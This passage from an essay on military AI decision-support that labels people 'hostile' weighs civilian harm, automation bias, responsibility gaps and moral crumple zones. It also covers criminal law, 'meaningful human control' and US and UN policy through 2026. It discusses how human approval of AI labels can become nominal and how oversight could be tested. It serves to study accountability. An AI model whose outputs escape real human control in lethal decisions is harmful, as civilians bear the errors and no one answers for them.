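The strongest argument for labels is that they might save civilians. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) focuses on the risks of decision-support systems but accepts that they can sometimes help protect civilians. She cites Meerveld and colleagues, whose 2023 article makes the case for adopting such systems in its title, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*.

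Suppose operators assess 1,000 men, 900 of them civilians. Using the video alone, they wrongly attack 4% of the civilians, or 36. With accurate labels they wrongly attack 2%, or 18, and stop just as many fighters. A force that left out the labels to protect the operators' judgement would kill 18 more civilians. Those civilians have dignity too, and it would be hard to tell their families that they died so that a human could make the decision in a better way.

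The figures are invented, and without a direct experiment on trained military operators, nobody should assume that a real system would halve the number of mistakes. If one did, the critics would need to address that reduction.

The software could show the operator what it has detected instead of labelling people hostile. If it bases that label on recognising a rifle, for example, it could display "rifle" and let her judge whether the man carrying it is hostile. She would still get much of the software's benefit. This works less well if the software's accuracy comes from hundreds of weak signs, none of which would mean much to her. The force would then have to choose between giving her a label she can't check and accepting more civilian deaths.

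Another proposal is to use labels only as warnings. The 18 lives in the example depend on labels that stop mistaken attacks, so the software could display "possible civilian" but never "hostile". But operators would soon learn what a missing warning means, and some would treat it as permission to fire.

### The same attacks with different screens

We can test whether automation bias explains the whole difference by holding accuracy and the operator's response constant. Two operators see the same 1,000 men, one with the video alone and the other with the video and labels. They attack the same people and make the same mistakes. Automation bias can't be the objection to the labels here, because the labels didn't change what anyone did. The argument about saving civilians doesn't apply either.

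Any remaining moral difference depends on how the operator with the labels reached her decisions. She may have fired whenever she saw "hostile" and only happened to match the other operator's attacks, or she may have examined each man carefully and treated the label as one piece of evidence.

| Objection to the label | She follows the label | She examines the man herself |
|---|---|---|
| Software applied a legal category | Remains | Remains, but her decision doesn't depend on it |
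| She judges the machine instead of the man | Remains | Disappears |
| She can't give a reason beyond the label | Remains, unless someone else has one | Disappears |
| Nobody who understands killing has judged him | Remains, unless someone else has done so | Disappears |
| She trusts the machine too much | Has no effect on who dies | Disappears |

If she only followed the labels, something seems to be missing even though the same people died. She couldn't tell any family what their relative had done, and she hadn't considered any of the men as a person whose life she was about to end. These objections would hold even if following the labels led to no more mistakes, which counts against the view that automation bias explains the whole moral difference between labelling and informing.

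If she examined every man herself, there is very little to object to. The screen showed the word "hostile", and someone else had chosen its meaning and threshold, but the operator without labels also worked under rules that someone else had written. This counts against the view that labelling a person is always wrong in itself.

The important moral difference is between judging someone and acting on a verdict one hasn't examined. An operator who sees a label can do either. If she sees only the video, she has to form at least some view of the man, however careless, before she fires. The two displays therefore differ in that the label lets her skip this judgment, even if she never does.

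### "Armed" instead of "hostile"

If the software displays "armed", several of the objections weaken. "Armed" is still a classification, and it will be wrong if the man is holding a pipe. But it concerns something visible, so the operator can compare it with the video. It also leaves her to decide whether the man belongs to the enemy, whether he is threatening anyone, and whether to attack. If she attacks, "he was carrying a rifle" is at least a reason about him, though it won't justify the attack if he was only guarding his house.

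Dobos and colleagues tested similar labels on 81 Australian officer cadets and trainee officers. Participants watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a person carried an object such as a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips were labelled correctly, some incorrectly and some not at all. The instructions warned that local civilians also carried weapons, and allowed participants to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The labels made no detectable difference to their decisions, apparently because participants relied on what they saw themselves. This is encouraging for labels that describe objects, but it doesn't show how participants would have responded to the label "hostile", or to an object they couldn't make out.

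"Armed" can also be more misleading than "hostile" if the operator treats the two as equivalent. Suppose the software displays "Armed, 95%" for a man in a town where half of the armed men and a tenth of the unarmed men are combatants. Even if the 95% is accurate, the chance that he is a combatant is only 48%. "Hostile, 87%" has a lower number but would support an attack much more strongly, if it were accurate and "hostile" meant "combatant".

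The operator's orders matter as much as the wording of the label. If her orders are to treat every armed man in the district as hostile, then labelling a man "armed" settles his status just as labelling him "hostile" would, even though the developers only trained the software to recognise weapons.

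## Who is responsible when a wrongly labelled person is killed

Suppose an operator fires at a man on a roof because software labelled him hostile, and investigators later find a length of pipe beside his body. The operator, the people who built the software and the commander who told her to use it all caused his death. Whether any of them deserves blame depends on what they could have done differently and on what they knew or should have known.

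Blame is only one kind of responsibility. An army can owe the victim's family an explanation and compensation even if nobody is to blame, and an operator can feel guilty for years about a death that wasn't her fault.

### What the operator can say in her defence

The operator could have held fire whether her screen gave her information about the person or labelled the person a threat, so she normally meets the control condition for responsibility. The two kinds of screen differ in how they affect her ability to meet the knowledge condition.

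If the operator had only the video, she mistook the pipe for a rifle herself. She has a good excuse if the light was poor and a careful operator would have made the same mistake, but not if water was dripping from the pipe and she didn't look closely.

If she also had the label, she can add that a tested system had classified the man as hostile. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, applies a test from the philosopher Ronald Milo to excuses like this. Ignorance excuses someone only if it made the act unavoidable and nobody could reasonably have expected her to avoid being ignorant. The operator meets the second condition if she had good grounds to trust the system and nothing on the screen contradicted the label. She fails it if she could have seen the dripping water, or if she knew that a quarter of the labels were wrong and had time to check this one.

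A label that reads "Hostile, 87%" changes the operator's defence. She can't claim she didn't know the man she killed might be a civilian, because the label implied a 13% chance that he was. She has to argue that the risk was worth taking. If 87% was enough to justify the attack, she isn't to blame, although the man was still wronged. If she knew the attack required 95%, she knowingly took too great a risk, which is usually worse than carelessness.

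The number may also be wrong. In the earlier example, a score that meant an 87% chance of being a combatant in testing meant a 43% chance in a town with fewer combatants. The operator took a 57% risk of killing a civilian but thought the risk was 13%. Unless she had reason to doubt the figure, we can blame her at most for accepting the smaller risk. Whoever released the figure without correcting it is responsible for the additional risk.

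### Users who can't question the system

Some philosophers think that heavy dependence on a computer removes the user's responsibility. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, Jeroen van den Hoven worries that computer users' "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". The computer lets them do more, but they can't think through what they are doing or account for it to others.

Van den Hoven, whose argument Rooksby sets out in detail, describes a kind of workplace where users can't follow what the computers are doing, the software may contain undiscovered errors, and people have to decide quickly without outside help. Users there can't question the system as they might question a human expert. A user may have good reason to trust the system but no way to check its output. Van den Hoven calls her "epistemically enslaved" and concludes that she isn't morally responsible for a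 disaster that results from the system's mistake. An operator with 20 seconds to decide and a score from a trained model fits this description closely.

Rooksby rejects the conclusion that people lose their moral autonomy when they rely on a computer they can't check. People also rely on experts they can't check, such as the mechanic who services their car, and she argues that nobody thinks this destroys their autonomy. She also denies that users have to believe the computer. An air traffic controller might see an aircraft heading for a runway that the system reports as clear. If the system is usually more reliable than her eyes, she may act on its report without believing it. Participants in the simulated drone experiments seem to have done something similar when they adopted the robot's answer without becoming more confident. People who defer in this way can argue that it was reasonable,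 but not that they had no choice.

Rooksby's other objection concerns how a user acts on false information. French police officers once shot and killed a driver because a computer record wrongly listed his car as stolen. Even if the officers had no reason to doubt the record, they could presumably have responded to a stolen car in a less deadly way. Rooksby thinks they can be answerable for that choice even if they aren't answerable for their false belief.

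Her argument is less convincing for a threat label. A record that a car is stolen doesn't justify killing its driver, so the officers still had much to decide after reading it. An operator's rules, however, may permit killing someone on the label "hostile" alone. The operator can still wait or look again if there is time, but a label that settles more of the decision leaves the operator with less discretion to answer for. If the software had only displayed "armed", the operator would have had more left to decide, as the police did.

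### Blame for earlier choices

An operator who couldn't have known better when she fired may still be to blame for putting herself in that position. We blame a drunk driver who can't brake in time, because he chose to drink before driving. In a chapter on civilian deaths caused by military teams of people and AI, Kate Devitt likewise thinks that badly informed people aren't blameworthy unless their own actions kept them from being informed.

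Suppose the operator skipped a course that explained why the software's probabilities were too high in towns with few combatants. To blame her for the death because she skipped it, we would have to show that she could have attended, that she could have foreseen this kind of mistake, and that she would not have fired if she had taken the course. If she would have fired anyway, skipping the course was wrong but doesn't explain the man's death.

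An operator can also be to blame for accepting the post. An experienced officer who volunteers for a job that allows 20 seconds per target can foresee that she won't be able to check the labels properly. A conscript assigned to the same desk may foresee this equally well but have much less choice, because he would go to prison for refusing.

Even if a tracing argument succeeds, it may justify less blame than seems appropriate for a death. If ten operators skip the course and only one later kills someone because of a false label, all ten took the same risk. Only she has a death to answer for, but it is hard to see why her decision to skip the course was worse than the others'.

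Van den Hoven also limits the excuse that dependence provides by giving users an earlier duty, a "meta-task responsibility" to make sure that conditions allow them to do their job without causing harm. Rooksby thinks this duty is too demanding for individual employees. An operator can't find software errors that the designers missed, and a junior officer is in a poor position to investigate whether false information came from her superiors. Rooksby gives the duty to the whole group, which must decide who will carry it out. Rooksby also recommends time, training and channels for complaints.

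This is fairer, but the operator still has a smaller duty to report that 20 seconds isn't enough, even if she can't change the rule. If her superiors ignore the report, they can't later claim they didn't know. Rooksby concedes that her own approach may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster, which is what has most worried writers on AI and war.

### The responsibility gap

It is usually clear who is responsible when an ordinary machine harms someone. If a crane drops a load on a person, we hold the driver responsible when the crane worked as its manual describes, and the manufacturer when the brakes failed. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this doesn't work for machines that learn, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. He thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic,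 or face harms for which it couldn't justly hold anyone responsible.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the military that this might happen, or if the machine had learned to make choices they couldn't foresee. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who didn't control the choice. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can act independently but can't bear full responsibility for what they do.

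Sparrow sees this as a reason not to use the weapons at all. He thinks respect for an enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for killing him, and that his relatives are entitled to know who that is and why he was killed. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to a weapon that normally leaves nobody to blame.

In decision support, a person always approves the attack, and Sparrow accepts that this avoids the problem in the short to medium term. But he expects the speed of combat to eventually push people out of the decision. He also gives an example close to the roof case, in which a fighter pilot relies on a display whose icons mark objects as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the same concern about software that supports military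 commanders, because dividing agency between people and machines may obscure who is responsible.

Sparrow excuses the commander because the commander didn't choose the autonomous aircraft's target. That reason doesn't excuse the pilot, who chose to fire. If the pilot has an excuse, it is that he reasonably believed the icon was correct. Even then, there is a responsibility gap only if everyone who helped produce the icon also acted reasonably.

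Matthias's point about unpredictability is also weaker for labels. Nobody may be able to predict how a trained model will classify a particular man, but the people who deploy it can measure how often it is wrong. From that they can estimate how many civilians will die, though not which ones, and that estimate is enough to require them to justify the policy. If they never measured the error rate, they are usually to blame for not knowing it.

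A gap in responsibility can still occur. Fighters might change their behaviour a week after careful testing, so that the signs that used to identify them now fit mostly civilians. When the first civilian is killed, the operator, the testers and the commander might all have acted reasonably. But this excuse is only valid for a short time, because a force that keeps using the system has a duty to find out whether it still works.

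### Commanders, designers and states

Many replies to Sparrow name someone who could take responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. Armed forces prefer to name the commander. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow objects that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its own targets. The comparison with artillery suits decision-support software better, because that software doesn't launch attacks. A commander who orders staff to act on labels that are sometimes wrong also accepts a known risk.

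*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) argues that the programmer can be responsible, because he controls when and how the system learns and can predict its general behaviour. This is most plausible if developers train the model once and leave it unchanged, and less plausible if the army keeps retraining it on its own records, which the developers may never see.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous system does. The victims' families would then have someone to hold to account, and a general who had to sign such an undertaking might ask harder questions about the error rate first. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy. For example, a minister may answer for a failure by resigning even if she couldn't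 have prevented it.

Devitt considers the responsibility of the military as an institution, drawing on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from civilian deaths that rules, procedures and training regularly produce. Crawford thinks militaries tend to treat the second kind as accidents, or to blame a few bad soldiers, although the organisation could prevent many of these deaths by changing how it works. She therefore regards military organisations as moral agents. Critics reply that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. That may be a reason not to blame it as we blame a person, but a state can still publish an investigation, pay compensation or change a threshold.

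### Four gaps instead of one

People disagree about this partly because they want different things when they demand that someone be responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, any of which can be missing while the others are present.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it could be missing after the attack on the roof |
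|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | The operator reasonably trusted the label, and nobody who produced it was careless |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | The operator can't explain why the software labelled the man hostile |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining their conduct to a public body | The military won't disclose the threshold, or a contractor keeps the model secret |
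| Active responsibility | Seeing and fulfilling one's duty to prevent harm | Developers leave civilian harm to the commander, who assumes the developers have dealt with it |

A court could convict an officer for the attack on the roof without the public learning anything about the software. An inquiry could also explain every step and find no one to blame. Knowing that a person approved the strike may identify someone to blame, but it does little to explain the software's role or the steps that led to the strike.

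Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that learning machines are not the only cause. Large organisations have long had a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. An old database entry, like the one at Minab, can create this problem without any machine learning. They also describe how software in public administration moved discretion from officials who met citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and out of public view. A threat label can similarly move discretion from soldiers to programmers and analysts.

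Some philosophers think gaps in blame are acceptable. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and that society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are unavoidable but reply that the argument assumes we already know what reasonable care requires. Engineers have standards for bridges, but there is no comparable agreement about how much testing a system that labels people as threats needs or how often its labels may be wrong.

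The comparison with bridges also leaves out that the force picks out the man on the roof and aims at him, whereas a collapsing bridge kills whoever is on it. His family could accept that nobody was careless and still demand to know why the force chose him.

### Who chose the features, the threshold and the review time

Much of what the operator could know depends on decisions other people made before her shift began. Suppose a commander wants decisions on 300 labelled people a day and assigns three officers for eight hours each. They have 4.8 minutes for each person. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, they can check only 72 people. By setting the quota, the commander has decided that 228 people will go without a proper check. If one label in ten is wrong and the force attacks everyone the officers haven't cleared, about 23 civilians will be attacked that day because nobody had time to check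 their cases properly.

Investigators who look only at the officers will find 23 careless approvals. Each officer may share the blame, especially if she could have refused to approve cases she hadn't checked. But the commander knew how many people and hours were available, and he could have lowered the quota or assigned more staff. He meets the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility for the pattern of deaths better than any officer meets them for most of the individual deaths.

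The same reasoning applies to whoever lowered the threshold. A person who knew that a looser threshold would add eleven civilians to the list for each combatant, as in the earlier example, couldn't call those civilians an unforeseen error. If officers using Lavender lowered the threshold when they were short of targets, as Abraham's sources said, they and the superiors who demanded more targets have to justify the added risk, even if nobody measured it.

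Developers who choose the features usually know less about where a force will use the software, but they can still foresee that people who flee bombing change their phones and addresses. They should therefore test how the model labels such people and report the result. Sparrow thinks that manufacturers who make a limitation clear pass responsibility for it to those who deploy the system anyway. This seems fair if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. A warning in a technical manual does little to help a commander who isn't told that a recommendation came from an algorithm, as the Washington Post reported happened in Israel. In that case, the people who decided what commanders would see are responsible for the commander's ignorance.

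How responsible each of these people is depends on their own conduct, not on how much blame the others bear. If the operator saw the dripping pipe and fired anyway, she is no less guilty because the threshold was reckless. But if she did everything she could, being the last person to act doesn't make the commander's fault hers.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people may still blame the last person in the chain. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

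Devitt discusses a 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software kept changing its classification of her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The safety driver was looking at her phone. A year earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, although researchers have known since the 1940s that people who monitor a system for long periods start to miss things. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

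The driver was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road, but it would be a mistake to ignore the people who had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous. Devitt calls military operators in such a position "cooked apples", in contrast to the "bad apples" who kill civilians deliberately. Cooked apples are conscientious people whose organisation puts them in situations where they can't realistically make good decisions. They may then blame themselves as well as be blamed by others.

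The cases in the earlier section fit Elish's idea only in part. The American military punished nobody for the Vincennes or the Kabul strike. But the Vincennes inquiry attributed the mistake to people under stress and cleared the ship's combat system. A finding of human error can therefore protect a system from criticism even when nobody is punished. This may be the worst result for the victims' families, because no individual is held responsible for the deaths and the organisation has less reason to change the display.

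### What criminal law requires

Criminal law covers much less conduct than moral blame does. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. (The United States and Israel have not joined it.) A mistake of fact is a defence if the attacker therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge. An operator who believed the label probably didn't commit this crime, even if she should have checked it more carefully.

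Some courts have applied a lower standard of fault. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, but not negligently. In Devitt's terms, a reckless person foresees a harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person fails to consider a harm that was probable. If the AI labels a person only as "hostile", recklessness is harder to prove, because the operator can say she never considered that the label might be wrong. A label that includes a probability, such as "hostile, 87%", is evidence that she did consider it. A prosecutor would still have to show that taking a 13% risk of error was unjustified in the circumstances.

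Showing the probability could thus expose a careful operator to more legal risk than showing only a label. A force might be tempted to hide the probability to protect its soldiers, but that would withhold information that could have saved the man on the roof.

Commanders can be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes that they knew, or should have known, their forces were committing. But this doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. If every operator made an honest mistake, there may be no such crime, and a commander who set a reckless threshold could not be convicted under this doctrine either. Prosecutors could try to charge him directly for the attacks he ordered. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might make people behind autonomous weapons criminally liable. Even when nobody is criminally liable,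 a state can owe compensation for its forces' unlawful acts, and an army can discipline or dismiss people for negligence.

### What people feel and whom they blame

Experiments can measure how responsible people feel and whom others hold responsible, but not who is actually responsible, since a guilty person may not feel responsible and observers may blame the wrong person. Feelings of responsibility and expectations of blame may still affect how carefully an operator acts.

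In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), a Belgian Royal Military Academy study, cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

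The study also measured the cadets' sense of agency indirectly and found that it rose in morally difficult situations. Such measures often rely on how people perceive time. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* explains that the interval between an action and its effect seems shorter when the action is voluntary. The cadets may therefore have felt strongly that difficult decisions were their own, even though they reported less responsibility when an AI advised them.

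How responsible people feel may depend on whether they had a real alternative. In the experiment *Don't blame me*, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, and software left them between one and six possible actions. No action could prevent a crash in the last emergency. Afterwards, people who had been left only one action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

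Even participants with only one action could reject it, much as an operator can decline a recommendation. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone, so the right to refuse evidently didn't feel like much of a choice. The experiment also suggests that a military force could make operators feel responsible without giving them more control, by adding a second option that nobody would sensibly choose. The paper warns designers against such "pseudo-choices". Its findings on blaming others are less clear. The abstract reports that participants' judgements about the AI and its developer did not change, but the results show that they rated the AI differently when they had one action instead of six.

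Outside observers also shift some responsibility to software. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to judge a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could warn of danger. Participants rated the responsibility of both on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and the assistant 47 points higher, but they still held the driver much more responsible. When the driver avoided a crash, they rated the active assistant 137 points higher than the inactive one, giving it far more credit for success than blame for failure.

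Participants did this even though they described the AI as a tool. In a follow-up with 194 people, participants assigned no additional responsibility to a warning device without AI when it was active. They still rated the driver 17 points lower, though this difference wasn't statistically significant in the main test. Because the follow-up was smaller, it doesn't firmly establish that only AI reduces the responsibility people assign to a driver. But it suggests that calling a targeting system "AI" could make the public more willing to assign part of the blame to a machine that can't be held accountable.

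Observers may also blame an operator more for holding fire than for attacking. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that could stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while they blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. If operators expect the same reaction, they have a personal reason to act on a "hostile" label even when they doubt it.

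## Human control in rules, procedures and interface design

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the requirement that people actually direct the use of force, not just formally approve it. Campaigners introduced the phrase in the debate about autonomous weapons, which may carry out an attack that no person has specifically approved. When AI only supports decisions, a person always approves the attack, so meaningful control has to require more than a person's presence.

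### Two tests of control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's influential *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions for such control. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

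The "system" here includes people and procedures as well as software. It would therefore not be under meaningful human control just because a person presses a button without understanding what it does. A machine that runs unsupervised could in principle be under meaningful human control.

One way to check for tracking is to change a fact that matters and see whether the outcome changes. For example, the attack should stop if the man on the roof is holding a pipe instead of a rifle. A label based on recognising rifles should change in that case, but one based on his phone contacts won't. An operator with the full video and enough time can still reject the label, so the system as a whole, which includes her, can respond to the change. A harder case is a man who left an armed group last year but still phones his brother, who is a member. The reason for attacking him has gone, but neither the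 score nor the video shows this.

Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, does badly on this test. In the 20-second check, officers checked whether the target was male, which is no reason to kill anyone. Officers also lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets, so the number of people labelled depended partly on demand, which was a human reason but had no bearing on whether any of those people were combatants. The target record for Minab also does badly because it stayed the same for years after part of the site became a school.

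The tracing condition fails in a different way. A developer may know how often the labels are wrong but not where the force will use them. The operator knows that she may kill someone but not what the 87% measures. Their combined knowledge doesn't meet the condition, because one person must have both kinds of understanding. A commander who knows the error rate, authorises the use of the labels and expects to answer for the deaths would meet it.

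Both conditions are matters of degree, which limits their use as rules. An operator who has read two pages about the software understands it better than one who hasn't, but the account gives an army no way to decide whether two pages are enough.

### Machines that make no moral decisions

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, define meaningful human control more strictly in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). Under their definition, people must be able to make all the moral decisions, with enough time and information to do so, and machines must make none. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, even if it does so only through later steps.

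They note that a system that automatically classifies contacts as friendly or hostile might well lead someone else to use force. By their own definition, labeling a contact "hostile" therefore looks like a moral decision, which a machine shouldn't make.

Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo does this when it hits the ship its operators chose. It is less clear whether an unmanned vessel does the same if it is told to attack any contact it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues think this depends on how much freedom the machine has to interpret its instructions, and that experts have to judge each case.

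Software has little freedom of this kind when it displays "armed" after detecting a rifle, but a lot when it works out for itself which of several hundred signs make a person "hostile", even if a commander approved that category in advance. This difference supports the earlier suggestion that labels should describe what the software has detected.

Taken literally, the definition rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, including outlining the man on the roof or choosing which clips the operator sees first. This is too strict, because hardly any modern targeting display could comply. It is more practical to ask which of these choices a person made in advance, and whether the operator can undo them.

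The person who defines "hostile" a month before an attack has plenty of time to think but can't know about the water tank, while the operator can see the tank but may have only a minute to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while letting people adjust them at the last moment. They also warn that someone handed a decision without the time or information to make it becomes a scapegoat for the design.

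### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive uses the term "judgment" rather than "control". According to a 2018 American government paper, the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation.

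The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the force has to test it again. These requirements would be useful for threat labels, but the directive applies only to weapon systems. Identification software built into a missile battery is part of a weapon, so the directive applies to it. A program that displays "hostile" to an analyst, who passes the name to a separate strike team, probably falls outside the directive, even though its label and error rate could be identical.

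The law of war still covers every attack. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report from the spring of 2026, Lyngaas writes that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output.

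In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which it did not publish. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and envisages future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them.

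In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls for systems that are controllable and "preserve clear lines of accountability", a requirement close to the tracing condition. But the directive is about weapons, so updating it won't help with threat labels unless the update also covers software that only advises.

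The Pentagon's general principles for responsible AI do cover such software, but they come from a 2021 memo, which doesn't have the force of a department instruction. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. But without monitoring, a force can't discover a drop in a system's performance, such as from 87% to 43%.

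### The approval button

In the spring of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," Lyngaas reports. The Pentagon also said a human operator had always been in the loop.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on 16 September titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing notice listed decision-support systems and the erosion of meaningful human control among the concerns. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that an approval button doesn't prove that a human is in control. Oliverio (2026) covered the hearing for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

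Hegseth and Mysyshyn could both be right, because his statement is about who makes the final decision and hers is about whether that person's decision makes a difference. An operator who approves every label has made every lethal decision in Hegseth's sense, but the same people would have died if a machine had approved every label automatically.

Approval rates don't show whether an operator is really checking the AI's labels. Suppose 95 out of 100 labels are right and an officer approves 95. She may have found all five mistakes, or she may have rejected five labels more or less at random, in which case she almost certainly approved at least four of the mistakes.

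A military force could test whether its officers catch wrong threat labels by planting some in an exercise. Airport security services do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice. The exercise would also have to count how many correct labels each officer rejected, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. If an officer rejected 45 of 50 planted errors and few correct labels, that would be much better evidence of human control than the existence of a button for rejecting labels, at least if she had as little time in the exercise as officers have in war.

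### The Red Cross, the United Nations and the treaty talks

International rules also concentrate on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of such systems. The resolution covers decision support but doesn't limit what a system may display. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect views, and the ICRC responded with a submission in April 2025.

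The ICRC accepts decision support as long as people determine whether an attack is lawful. Wolf cites its submission among the publications that stress the duty to verify targets. The ICRC is much stricter about autonomous weapons and wants states to ban those designed to attack people. Its position would therefore forbid a weapon from attacking the man on the roof based on its own classification, but would let an operator consult the same classification before attacking him. This distinction makes sense only if the operator uses the classification as an aid to her own judgement.

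In October 2026, 163 states at the General Assembly supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

The negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They left open whether it would be binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one.

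Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover AI systems that label people as threats, because a person approves each attack. It could also give armed forces a reason to keep a nominal operator. If any human approval counted as control, an army could comply by having someone sit at a screen for 20 seconds per target. The treaty's definition of human control could therefore matter a good deal for decision-support systems, even if the treaty never mentions them.

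### Precautions before the operator sees anything

Lawyers who write about AI and the duty to verify have mostly considered the operator's time, knowledge and biases. Wolf looks for precautions that don't depend on the operator. He argues that the duty to verify covers every stage of the process, including identification. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it mistook the embassy for a different building, not because anyone considered an embassy a lawful target.

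If analysts working without software wrongly classify fewer civilians as threats than analysts working with it, using the slower human method is a possible precaution. A force therefore has to measure the error rates of its own analysts as well as those of the software, and compare the two methods, before it can say that it has done everything feasible.

Wolf also points out that established procedures don't separate classification from identification. A force using software like Lavender could add a second form for checking whether the person in the house is the person on the list, which might catch the kind of mistaken identity that B. described.

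Software can do some of the checking too. Several targeting experts hope that automated comparisons with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review, according to Bloomberg. A play area was visible on Google Earth at Minab nine years before the strike. But senior commanders reportedly set aside the alerts the platform gave, so they might have set aside another warning too. A warning would be harder to ignore if the target stayed off the strike list until someone had resolved the warning and signed for it.

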